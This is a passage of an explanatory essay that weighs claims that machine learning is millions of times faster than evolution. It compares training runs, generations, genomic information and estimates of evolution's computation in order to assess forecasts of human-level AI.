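T cancels out. If machines had come 40% of the way in 70 years, setting T at 600 million years would make R about 3.4 million and the total time 175 years. If we started evolution's clock with the first life instead, R would rise to about 22 million, but the total would still be 175 years, which is just 70 divided by 0.4. Measuring R this way therefore requires knowing what fraction of the way machines have come, which is already enough to make the forecast. Without that fraction, we have to take R from something else, such as memory or horses.

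In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, in the areas he knew best. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. If we treat that distance as evolution's 600 million years, the speed-up factor is 1.5 to 3 million. So machine learning could be millions of times faster than evolution and still take centuries to reach human-level AI.

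Other people's guesses differ widely. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated the answers of about 15 experts whom Hanson had asked and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Applying the same method to 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave 36 years. Experience explains part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten implied 24. Newcomers may have seen only the fast recent years, and 67% of all respondents thought progress was speeding up. A speed-up factor based on these answers would vary just as much, but the disagreement would be harder to see in such a large number.

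### Scales without animals

More careful scales now exist, but they compare AI with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests of human cognition into a score on which 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 95% in the second half of 2028. Two points are weak evidence for a linear trend, especially since both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

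In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) instead assessed the missing abilities one at a time. They judged that most needed only ordinary engineering, but that long-term memory needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who had worked on the scale, gave a 50% chance that AI would score above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Neither calculation involves evolution.

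Evolution would be hard to add afterwards. A dog learns its way around a new house and remembers it for years, so it should get some points for long-term memory, where GPT-5 scores zero. But it would get none for reading or mathematics, where GPT-5 has full marks. The dog's total would be far below GPT-5's, but we couldn't tell from the totals how many million years of evolution lie between them.

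In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose rating AI systems on ten mental faculties by the percentage of adults they outperform. On that scale, nearly all the progress evolution made from worm to ape would score at or near zero. They write that there is "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI, but remark in passing that artificial systems are improving "at a pace that makes evolution pale in comparison". That may well be true, but nobody can calculate how much faster they are improving without such a framework.

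*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare natural selection with two faster processes, one that adds learning and one that adds both learning and deliberate search. All three start from the same mix of variants and have the same target. If learning is fast enough and the target demanding enough, the process with deliberate search needs the fewest generations on average and natural selection alone needs the most. A speed ratio has a clear meaning in this model because the start and finish are fixed, but there is no agreement on either for evolution and AI.

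### Can a rough factor rule out extreme dates?

Someone could accept all this and still argue that a rough factor is better than none. If machines are at least 100,000 times faster than evolution, then even 3.8 billion years of evolution would take them at most 38,000 years, so human-level AI can't be millions of years away.

That is true if the factor measures progress towards intelligence, but it does very little to settle when human-level AI will arrive. Hardly anyone expects a wait of a million years. People disagree about whether it is a few years or several decades away, and the table's range includes both. The upper limit also no longer holds if progress stalls. AI's progress since 1940 is a better reason to dismiss 38,000 years, and we can see that progress without looking at evolution.

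Evolution may work better as an upper limit on the computation required than on the number of years. Even that limit is loose. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* discusses a forecast whose evolution-based version doesn't reach a 50% chance until about 2090.

Harari's prediction that the AI amoeba could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years may depend little on the biology. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying in a talk that evolution from amoeba to dinosaur took "hundreds of thousands of years", which would make AI between 5,000 and 90,000 times faster. It actually took more than a billion years. Correcting the error raises the factor to at least 50 million but leaves the forecast unchanged.

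## Which part of evolution's work does training an AI repeat?

A speed-up factor compares two processes, so it means little unless both do the same job. Natural selection gave people brains that can learn, but every child still has to learn to read, using knowledge that other people built up over thousands of generations. Training turns a language model from random parameters into a program that can write code and explain photosynthesis. That could count as a fast rerun of evolution, of a childhood or of human culture, and researchers disagree about which.

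### How the pairing changes the ratio

Suppose one training run takes three months and produces a model as capable as a person. The speed-up factor then depends on what we compare the run with.

| Natural process | Time it took | Counterpart in AI | Time it took | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution since the first nervous systems | 600 million years | One training run | 3 months | 2.4 billion |
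| Culture since people had modern minds | 60,000 years | One training run | 3 months | 240,000 |
| One childhood | 20 years | One training run | 3 months | 80 |
| Evolution since the first nervous systems | 600 million years | AI research since 1956 | 70 years | 8.6 million |

The figure of 60,000 years comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The factors range from 80 to 2.4 billion, even though three of them are based on the same three months of training. The comparison with AI research also counts the decades of failed ideas and trial runs that made the final run possible. Its result is close to Moravec's ten million only because both divide about 600 million years by about 70.

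The comparison with childhood reverses if we measure data instead of time. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is about the size of machine learning's proposed speed advantage over evolution but favors the human learner.

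### The genome as source code

Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that training corresponds to a lifetime. On this view, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to build and train a network. Childhood corresponds to running that code, and adult thinking corresponds to what the trained network does. No algorithm corresponds to natural selection, because the engineers do its work.

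The size of the genome is good evidence that most of what evolution passed on is closer to a recipe for learning than to a finished set of parameters. The genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each take up less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex alone has more than 100 trillion synapses. A genome that small can't specify the strength of every connection. Byrnes later conceded that counting synapses is a poor way to measure how much a brain has stored, but thought the conclusion would hold even under very cautious assumptions. Patel compares the genome with a leading AI model, whose parameters fill terabytes, a thousand times more space.

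Byrnes also doubts that engineers will ever automate the search for such a recipe. Automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand. An image recognizer, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second but has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms meet neither condition, because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out.

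The time needed to test each candidate learner would severely limit an evolution-like search. A proper test would have to let the candidate learn about the world from nothing, which Byrnes expects to take at least weeks or months. The search would therefore produce few results, and these would provide only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings but far too little to invent a new kind of learner. Instead of waiting for the search, programmers would look at what went wrong, form a theory and change the code. The Wright brothers also worked this way, taking ideas from soaring birds.

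If Byrnes is right, the relevant speed-up factor is how much faster engineers are than evolution, and the length of a training run matters only because it limits how often engineers can test their ideas.

### The objection from automated search

A commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored the "bitter lesson". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), used that name in 2019 for a pattern in the history of AI in which methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that learn with more computation. Perhaps hand-designed learning algorithms will lose in the same way. The commenter cited an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method people had invented decades earlier.

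Byrnes replied that the search had found much less than it seemed. It supplied one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, to a system that otherwise needed thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also designed the search to include existing methods among the options. Every success that Sutton cited for the bitter lesson was a learning algorithm that people had written.

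Another reader objected, more convincingly, that automated search did almost none of the design work in aviation but already does most of it in machine learning, where trained models had improved enormously while the procedures for training them had barely changed. The reader added that the language model GPT-3 could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, which looks like learning. To this reader, slow progress in automating the whole job suggested that doing so might take perhaps 10^33 operations instead of 10^28, but didn't rule it out. Byrnes granted that analogies with aviation have limits, but didn't think GPT-3 was the right kind of learner, because it couldn't keep expanding its knowledge without further training.

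Developments since 2021 partly support the second reader. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that models given a million tokens of context are very good at learning from it. Karpathy recalled research in which a network that had learned to fit straight lines to examples appeared to run something like gradient descent internally. Gradient descent has therefore produced a way of learning that nobody programmed, and in that respect it resembles evolution.

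Training also fills the model with facts, which the genome has little room for. Byrnes had predicted that teaching a model facts would conflict with teaching it how to learn, because a model that already knows what is in a biology textbook gains nothing from being able to learn it. Karpathy similarly suspects that today's models rely too heavily on what they remember. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

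### Is pretraining a substitute for evolution?

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Karpathy calls it "crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but imitating the internet also produces a model with built-in knowledge and ability, which reinforcement learning can then improve. Karpathy thinks the result is a different kind of mind, more like a ghost than an animal.

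Patel objected that evolution gives us the algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this but said that pretraining does both, since the model also learns ways of solving problems from patterns in the text.

Amodei puts pretraining somewhere between evolution and the learning people do on the spot. Models start as blank slates, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions wired to particular senses and muscles, so training has to supply some of what evolution gave people. He puts reinforcement learning there too, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning.

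Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the match is weaker. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that pretraining is meant to do the jobs of both evolution and childhood but has no real human counterpart. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less than a model, but understands what they know more deeply. Evolution may also have supplied emotional guidance that text doesn't. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. If people use evolved emotions to judge how well they are doing, a model might need another way to judge that.

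In an interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Sutton denied that imitating text gives a model a useful starting point. He argued that a model that only predicts what people would write has no goal and so can't tell a good action from a bad one, whereas animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only "a small veneer on the surface".

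Karpathy, Amodei and Sutskever all think pretraining does some of evolution's work, but none of them thinks it repeats the process. If pretraining does an unknown share of evolution's job and an unknown share of a childhood's, the speed ratio could be almost anywhere between 80 and 2.4 billion. If Sutton is right that language models have skipped what evolution gave squirrels, we can learn little from their fluency about how much of evolution's work machines have done.

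### Does evolution explain the data gap?

One argument for comparing AI training to evolution is that people need little data because their ancestors already did the learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument. It treats each ancestor's life as one trial in an evolutionary search that shaped our drives, and it also counts the years of childhood experience a person has before learning a particular skill. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move.

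The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) with a simple platform game. They disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects so that players could no longer guess what each one did. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the disguised one. An AI agent playing a smaller version was barely affected by most of the changes, because it had never made those guesses. The experiment shows how much people rely on what they already know, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge came from their genes or from earlier experience, because the players had already had years to learn.

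Sutskever suggests a way to tell whether people learn from less data because evolution gave them a head start or because they have a better general method of learning. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may well have given us a large head start in both. But they didn't need to write code, so if people still learn to program from much less data than a model needs, the reason is probably a better method. Patel adds that the gap remains after pretraining, which should have made up for evolution's head start. Someone who has finished school can learn a new programming language without a large team of teachers, but a pretrained model still needs an enormous number of examples.

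Byrnes replied to the LessWrong essay that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could train for 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author partly agreed, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that test, which would be fairer than comparing token counts.

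### How much faster is culture?

Culture is a separate way of accumulating knowledge, and Pope estimates its speed in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Pope starts from the rate of two brain updates a second, or about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation. Most of what people learn dies with them, so Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 enters the culture. That leaves 126,000 updates per generation, compared with the one update evolution makes, so by this estimate culture is about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

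Pope calls the assumptions conservative, and the rate of two updates a second may be. But nobody has measured the share of learning that is passed on, and the answer is proportional to it. If one part in a million survives, the factor is about 1,260. The estimate should count only what is both new and lasting, which could be a far smaller share, since people can pass knowledge on without adding to it, as Japan's swordsmiths have done with their nearly unchanged craft. Pope also assumes that an update in one brain achieves as much as a whole generation of selection, and suspects that it achieves more, but the two change such different things that it is hard to say.

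A constant factor of 100,000 doesn't fit history either. By Patel's dates, people had modern minds 60,000 years ago but took up farming only 10,000 years ago. At 100,000 times evolution's speed, the 50,000 years in between would have equaled five billion years of evolution, longer than life has existed. Perreault's much smaller lead for artifacts doesn't refute Pope, because it concerns the sizes of objects, not knowledge. But Pope's calculation shows only that culture could be far faster than genes, and the figure of 100,000 is one illustration among many.

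Pope argues that evolution offers no lessons about the pace of AI progress. Before culture, almost everything each generation learned was lost, so the results of billions of brain updates disappeared for every update made by natural selection. Human progress took off when people found a way to keep some of what they learned. AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. Each new model also uses far more computation than the last, so reusing all the earlier computation would help developers much less than culture helped humans. Progress could still speed up for other reasons, such as AI doing AI research.

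Patel suggested that models get the benefits of culture automatically, because developers can train them on the same text and on each other's output. Karpathy only partly agreed. Models can read human culture, but in 2025 he saw nothing like models writing books for other models and building on them. If he is right, machines could still gain something from a culture of their own, and we would underestimate what they can do later if we judged by their progress so far. By Pope's argument, that gain would probably be smaller than the one humans got from culture.

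### What machines inherit

A popular version of the speed claim is that engineers took a few years to build a machine that recognizes cats, while evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an animal that could. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, objects that the machine didn't evolve: "WE evolved it". Computers would stop improving if people died out. The engineers' brains are a product of those hundreds of millions of years, so the machine's history includes that time too.

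Besides relying on engineers, language models learn from text that people wrote, using architectures that people designed. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask defends this reliance on human work against Sutton. Trask argues that even if babies don't learn by imitation, a machine that didn't imitate would need an enormous amount of computation to rediscover what nature and humanity have already learned.

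Scaruffi's objection refutes the claim that machines have repeated 600 million years of evolution in 70 years, but it weakens forecasts of human-level AI much less. Evolution's T cancels out, so a forecast needs only the distance left and the pace from here. The help machines have had doesn't change the forecast, as long as that help continues.

That condition is harder to meet for text than for engineers. Engineers will still be available next year, and AI now does part of their research. But Sutskever points out that the supply of pretraining data is finite, and Sutton expects models that depend on human text to reach the limits of that text and be overtaken by systems that learn from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. Progress could speed up once machines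 stop depending on people, if Sutton is right, or slow down, if Trask is, because machines would have to do more of evolution's work themselves.

For now, AI companies are adding to the human knowledge that their models learn from. Patel says they pay hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to learn, down to specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files, and that the firms supplying this data earn billions of dollars a year. AI companies also generate new examples through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the attempts that pass a check are kept. The recent pace of AI therefore depends partly on how fast people can write down what they know, and a comparison with natural selection can't predict how long that will last.

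## Can a generation be compared with a training step?

Natural selection works one generation at a time and gradient descent one training step at a time, so one might compare them by counting generations and steps. Humans and chimpanzees split about 6.5 million years ago, which is about 260,000 generations on the human side at 25 years each.

A single training run can take more steps than that. The Allen Institute for AI published its language model Olmo 3 with the training data and settings, so anyone can work out the number of steps. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version used 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44.5 days, including restarts after crashes. Each step used a batch of about 8.4 million tokens, so the run took about 656,000 steps, or one every six seconds.

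| | Human line since the split | Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in total | 260,000 generations | 656,000 steps | 2.5 |
| Rounds per year | 0.04 generations | 5.4 million steps | 135 million |

The two ratios differ by a factor of about 53 million, which is simply 6.5 million years divided by 44.5 days.

The larger ratio would be a speed-up factor only if a training step achieved as much as a generation. In that case, 260,000 steps would take a model from an ape's abilities to ours in less than 18 days. Olmo 3 trained for more than twice that long and is nowhere near human-level AI. It also started from random parameters, not from an ape's brain, so perhaps we should count more of evolution's generations. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations in the half a billion years since brains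 began to evolve. By that count, Olmo 3 had about 1/150 as many training steps as evolution had generations, instead of 2.5 times as many.

### Neither unit has a fixed size

In each generation, natural selection acts on a whole population of slightly different genomes at once and makes some gene variants a little more common. A training step runs one network on 8.4 million tokens and combines the errors into a single adjustment of all 32 billion parameters.

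Engineers can change the number of steps just by choosing a different batch size. The smaller version of Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, used batches half as large and took 1.4 million steps, more than twice as many as the larger version. Yet the larger version scored 61.9 against 54.7 on a set of mathematics tests and 39.7 against 30.7 on programming. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but doubling it doesn't make a step twice as useful. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that took only 100,000 steps, fewer than the generations since the split from chimpanzees.

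Steps differ in size even within one run. The learning rate of the larger Olmo 3 rose from zero over the first 2,000 steps and ended at about a tenth of its peak, so a late step changed the parameters much less than a step at the peak would have with the same gradient. The number of steps per year also depends on the budget. The team trained on 512 chips for the first nine and a half days and then on 1,024, which should have roughly doubled the steps per day without making any step more useful.

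Generations also vary in how much evolutionary change they bring. Mice have remained small rodents since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, even though, at two generations a year, they have had 13 million generations in that time, 50 times as many as we have had.

Population size also affects how many generations evolution needs, but less than proportionally. By the formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If it gives a 3% advantage, it has a 6% chance of spreading each time it appears, so the population waits about 1,700 generations on average for a copy that succeeds. That copy then takes another 900 or so to spread to everyone. In a population of five million, the mutation appears five times as often, so the wait falls to about 330 generations, but the spread takes slightly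 longer, about 1,030. Having five times as many animals per generation therefore reduces the total only from roughly 2,600 generations to 1,400.

### Why selection supplies about one bit per generation

The bit, a unit from information theory, doesn't depend on how anyone divides the work into rounds. It is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of eight such options takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one.

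The simplest case is a population of clones. Each animal has two offspring identical to itself, and the worse half of the offspring die. Suppose a fraction p of the population has the best genome. Even if all of their offspring survive, their share of the survivors is at most p ÷ ½, or 2p. Singling out a genome with a share of p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so one generation supplies at most

log₂(1/p) − log₂(1/2p) = 1 bit

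If one animal in 1,024 has the best genome, that genome needs at least ten generations to take over, and the population gains ten bits along the way. Larger families raise this limit of one bit per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of parents who have 16 offspring, of whom only two survive to breed. Cutting 16 down to 2 takes three halvings, so the limit is three bits per generation. Real selection falls short of these limits because many animals die from bad luck rather than because of their genes.

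In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured the information in a genome by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. He assumed that selection replaces one gene variant at a time with a fitter one. For each replacement, animals with the old variant must die young or leave fewer offspring, and information accumulates in proportion to this loss. Kimura's standard value for the loss, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained on the order of 100 million bits, or about 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian. That fits about one generation a year.

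Worden first published a limit of this kind in 1995. He counts only information that shows in an animal's body or behavior. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. Worden's limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for n offspring per pair, which gives one bit for four offspring. He argues that it holds with or without sex. The limit is a long-run average, so evolution can exceed it briefly. For example, a descendant of moles could regain eyes within a few generations if moles still had the genes for eyes but they were switched off. Worden concedes that the original proof wasn't rigorous.

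Evolution will usually be much slower than this limit. Worden imagines a fish that evolves a sense organ for detecting electric fields, which requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. By chance, one fish in 16 has the first four bits right. Fish with these four bits take about 130 generations to become half the population, and only then can the next stage really begin. The whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

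### What sex changes

The argument about clones relied on the best genome at most doubling its share each generation. Sexual reproduction can break that limit, because two parents with different good genes can have a child with more good genes than either. The physicist David MacKay published a model of this in a 2003 textbook, which Worden describes in order to attack it. In the model, a genome is a row of G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains at most roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with sex.

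If each animal's genome has 10,000 positions set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50, and the better half of the population averages about 40 more. Their children inherit this higher average but still vary, because each gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, so selection can add nearly as much in the next generation. The gains shrink as good variants become universal. But if the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance, it could have nearly all 10,000 positions right within a few hundred generations, compared with 10,000 generations at one bit per generation. Clones do worse because the survivors soon become almost identical, and further progress then depends on new mutations, which are mostly harmful.

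Worden objects that fitness never adds up like this. Cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and a chain fails if one of its enzymes fails, so the contributions of different genes should at least multiply. A complex organ is even more sensitive to errors, since one wrongly connected type of nerve cell can ruin an otherwise correct circuit.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of evolution's outcomes from what they would have been by chance. The most a population can gain in a generation is

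k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 without sex and 2 with it. Killing the worse half makes C equal to one bit. In a sexual population of 10,000, the limit is then 20,000 bits, not one.

A population can approach this higher limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a variant spread faster, but the information gained depends only on which variant eventually spreads to the whole population. In a population of 100, a new gene copy is certain to spread to all the animals at once only if its carrier is the only one allowed to breed, and the population then gains one bit per unit of C. A very slight advantage raises the copy's chance of spreading to the whole population only a little above 1 in 100, but it takes so little selection that the gain is up to 100 bits per unit of C.

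A simulation by Hledík and colleagues answers part of Worden's objection. They gave each animal 1,000 genes whose effects on fitness multiplied. Once the population had settled, selection maintained 88 bits of information with a C of only 0.0012. At that C, gaining 88 bits at a rate of one bit per unit of C would have taken about 73,000 generations, but the researchers gave the population 5,000 to settle. The simulation didn't include organs that fail when one part is wrong, so the objection still stands for those.

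The right limit therefore probably depends on what was evolving. Brains could grow quickly if thousands of genes each affect their size slightly, but a new circuit whose parts all have to fit together would evolve much more slowly. Worden thinks human brains expanded mostly by adding more of the same circuits, which the newer theory allows to happen quickly.

The table applies each rate to the 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees.

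| Model | Bits per generation | Information since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's electric sense organ | 0.03 | 1 kilobyte |
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Clones, with the better half surviving | 1 | 33 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, with N = 10,000 and C = 0.03 | 600 | 20 megabytes |
| MacKay's model with sex, for a genome of 100 million bits | about 10,000 | 12.5 megabytes (the whole genome) |

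The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest. Hledík and colleagues don't think evolution sustained a rate close to 600 bits per generation, because some selection was strong and some reversed earlier gains. But their proof means we can't treat one bit per generation as a law for animals that reproduce sexually.

### How much can a genome keep?

Selection also has to protect the information a species already has, because new copying errors arise in every generation. Mammals make about one error per 100 million DNA letters copied, and each harmful error persists until some animal dies or fails to breed because of it. Yudkowsky estimated from this that a species with one bit of selection per generation can maintain only about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

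Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, but the simulation didn't match it. Wei Dai, a programmer, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the error rate. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if this held generally, the whole human genome could be meaningful. Hledík and colleagues' formula for weak selection has the same inverse-square form when mutations are common in the population. So 25 megabytes is not a reliable upper limit.

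The amount of DNA that does something useful can also exceed the amount of information that selection supplies. A commenter compared evolution to a programmer who starts with a lot of randomly generated code and can correct only a limited number of bits. In the finished program, far more bits may matter than the few the programmer corrected. Yudkowsky agreed that something similar happens in genomes. When an accident duplicates a whole gene, a few changes can make the second copy code for a different working protein.

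### A genome next to a model

The human genome can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The parameters of the larger Olmo 3 model, stored at 16 bits each, take up 64 gigabytes, about 85 times as much. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining data at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token, which is more than 30,000 times the genome's maximum.

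We could use these sizes to calculate another speed-up factor. 64 gigabytes spread over 656,000 steps is about 780,000 bits per step. At one bit per generation, each step would be worth 780,000 generations, and training would be about 100 trillion times faster than evolution in bits per year. At 600 bits per generation, the factor drops to about 175 billion.

Neither number means much, because 64 gigabytes is the space the parameters take up, and they took up just as much before the first training step, when they were random and the model could do nothing. Models of the same size can also differ widely in ability. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 2 scored 4.6%. Olmo 3.1 Think, which has the same number of parameters but learned to reason at length before answering, scored 80.6%. A larger model can even score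 lower than a smaller one. Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 39.7 on the mathematics tests where the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 61.9.

The same is true of genomes. Even on the most generous estimate in the table, the genetic changes since our split from chimpanzees would fit on an old memory stick, yet they helped to make language and mathematics possible. People also needed culture for both, but chimpanzees raised among humans don't learn to write proofs, so culture alone isn't enough.

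### Did a small genome help?

A genome's limited capacity might have been an advantage. Because the genome is far too small to describe every synapse, evolution had to find compact rules for growing a brain and for learning from experience. Compact rules often generalize better than stored answers. For example, the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length, while a table of all the products of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries and is useless for five-digit numbers. If this argument is right, a bit in the genome is worth much more than a bit in a neural network, and comparing their sizes understates what evolution achieved.

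The argument is plausible, but training compresses information too. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 22 terabytes of text but has only 64 gigabytes of parameters, so it could not have memorized most of the text. Even if ordinary compression software shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the parameters could hold only about 3% of it. The model therefore also has to learn patterns, even though it has much more room than a genome.

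The genome also probably had enough space. According to Hledík and colleagues, less than 15% of human DNA shows detectable signs of selection, though the rest may hold some information spread thinly across many letters. Yudkowsky notes that extra DNA puts very little burden on an animal. If something did limit how much information the genome held, it was more likely the number of bits that selection could supply than the space to store them.

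A tight limit on genome size doesn't always lead to general learning either. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed to viruses whose genomes have to fit inside a rigid shell. Some of them compress their genomes by making several proteins from the same stretch of DNA, but a virus has no brain and learns nothing during its life. Whether compact rules become rules for learning depends on what selection rewards, which we can't infer from the number of generations or the size of the genome.

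## How much computation did evolution use?

Counting generations or bits leaves out the work of finding out which animals were fitter. Computation might be a better common unit, because developers already measure training in FLOP and we can treat a brain as a kind of computer. If we knew how many FLOP all the brains in evolutionary history had performed, we could compare that total with a training run's. Published estimates of evolution's total range from about 3×10^38 to 10^70 FLOP, and some don't follow from their own inputs.

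### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They left out everything before the first neurons, which makes the problem much smaller because the world contains about 5×10^30 bacteria and similar single cells, but only about 10^19 insects.

Insects make up much of the animal life on land, so the estimate starts with them. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there are 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. This figure is deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Humans add little to it, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, or less than one ten-millionth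 of the total.

The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments add another three or four orders of magnitude, for a maximum of about 10^10. At the other extreme, models that treat whole groups of neurons as units can bring the cost down to between 1 and 10 FLOP per neuron. So the world's neurons run at

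10^25 neurons × 1 to 10^10 FLOP per second each = 10^25 to 10^35 FLOP per second

To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than that, at 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but its lower end is a thousand times too low. It would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP per second, and all of the models need more than that.

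A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, so the corrected total is 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 FLOP. This total doesn't depend on how long the rerun takes, since a computer half as fast would take two years.

The correction strengthens one of the paper's arguments. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, wouldn't be enough to rerun evolution. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16 FLOP per second, and they assumed a tenfold increase every 6.7 years. A century of that growth adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would just about reach their published low end of 10^31 but falls well short of the corrected 10^34.

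### Counting worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the report's six starting points is the evolution anchor, the computation done by all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. The calculation is short:

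10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP per second each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The period starts with the origin of animals about 600 million years ago, so it lasts 2×10^16 seconds before rounding. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor over that period was tiny, and uses nematodes, a group of small worms, as a stand-in. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so 10,000 FLOP per second is roughly one operation per synapse per second.

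Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, do nearly as much computation as all those worms, but the population became this large only very recently. The ten million people who might have lived before farming would have computed at only a thousandth of the worms' rate. If we count only the human line since the split from chimpanzees, and generously assume that it always had ten million members with modern brains, the total is 2×10^36 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of 10^41. As with the number of years, the answer depends heavily on where we start counting.

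Cotra's total is well within the range that Shulman and Bostrom published but slightly below the corrected range. It is lower mainly because a nematode has only about 300 neurons, so 10^21 nematodes have about 3×10^23 neurons, about thirty times fewer than in the earlier estimate.

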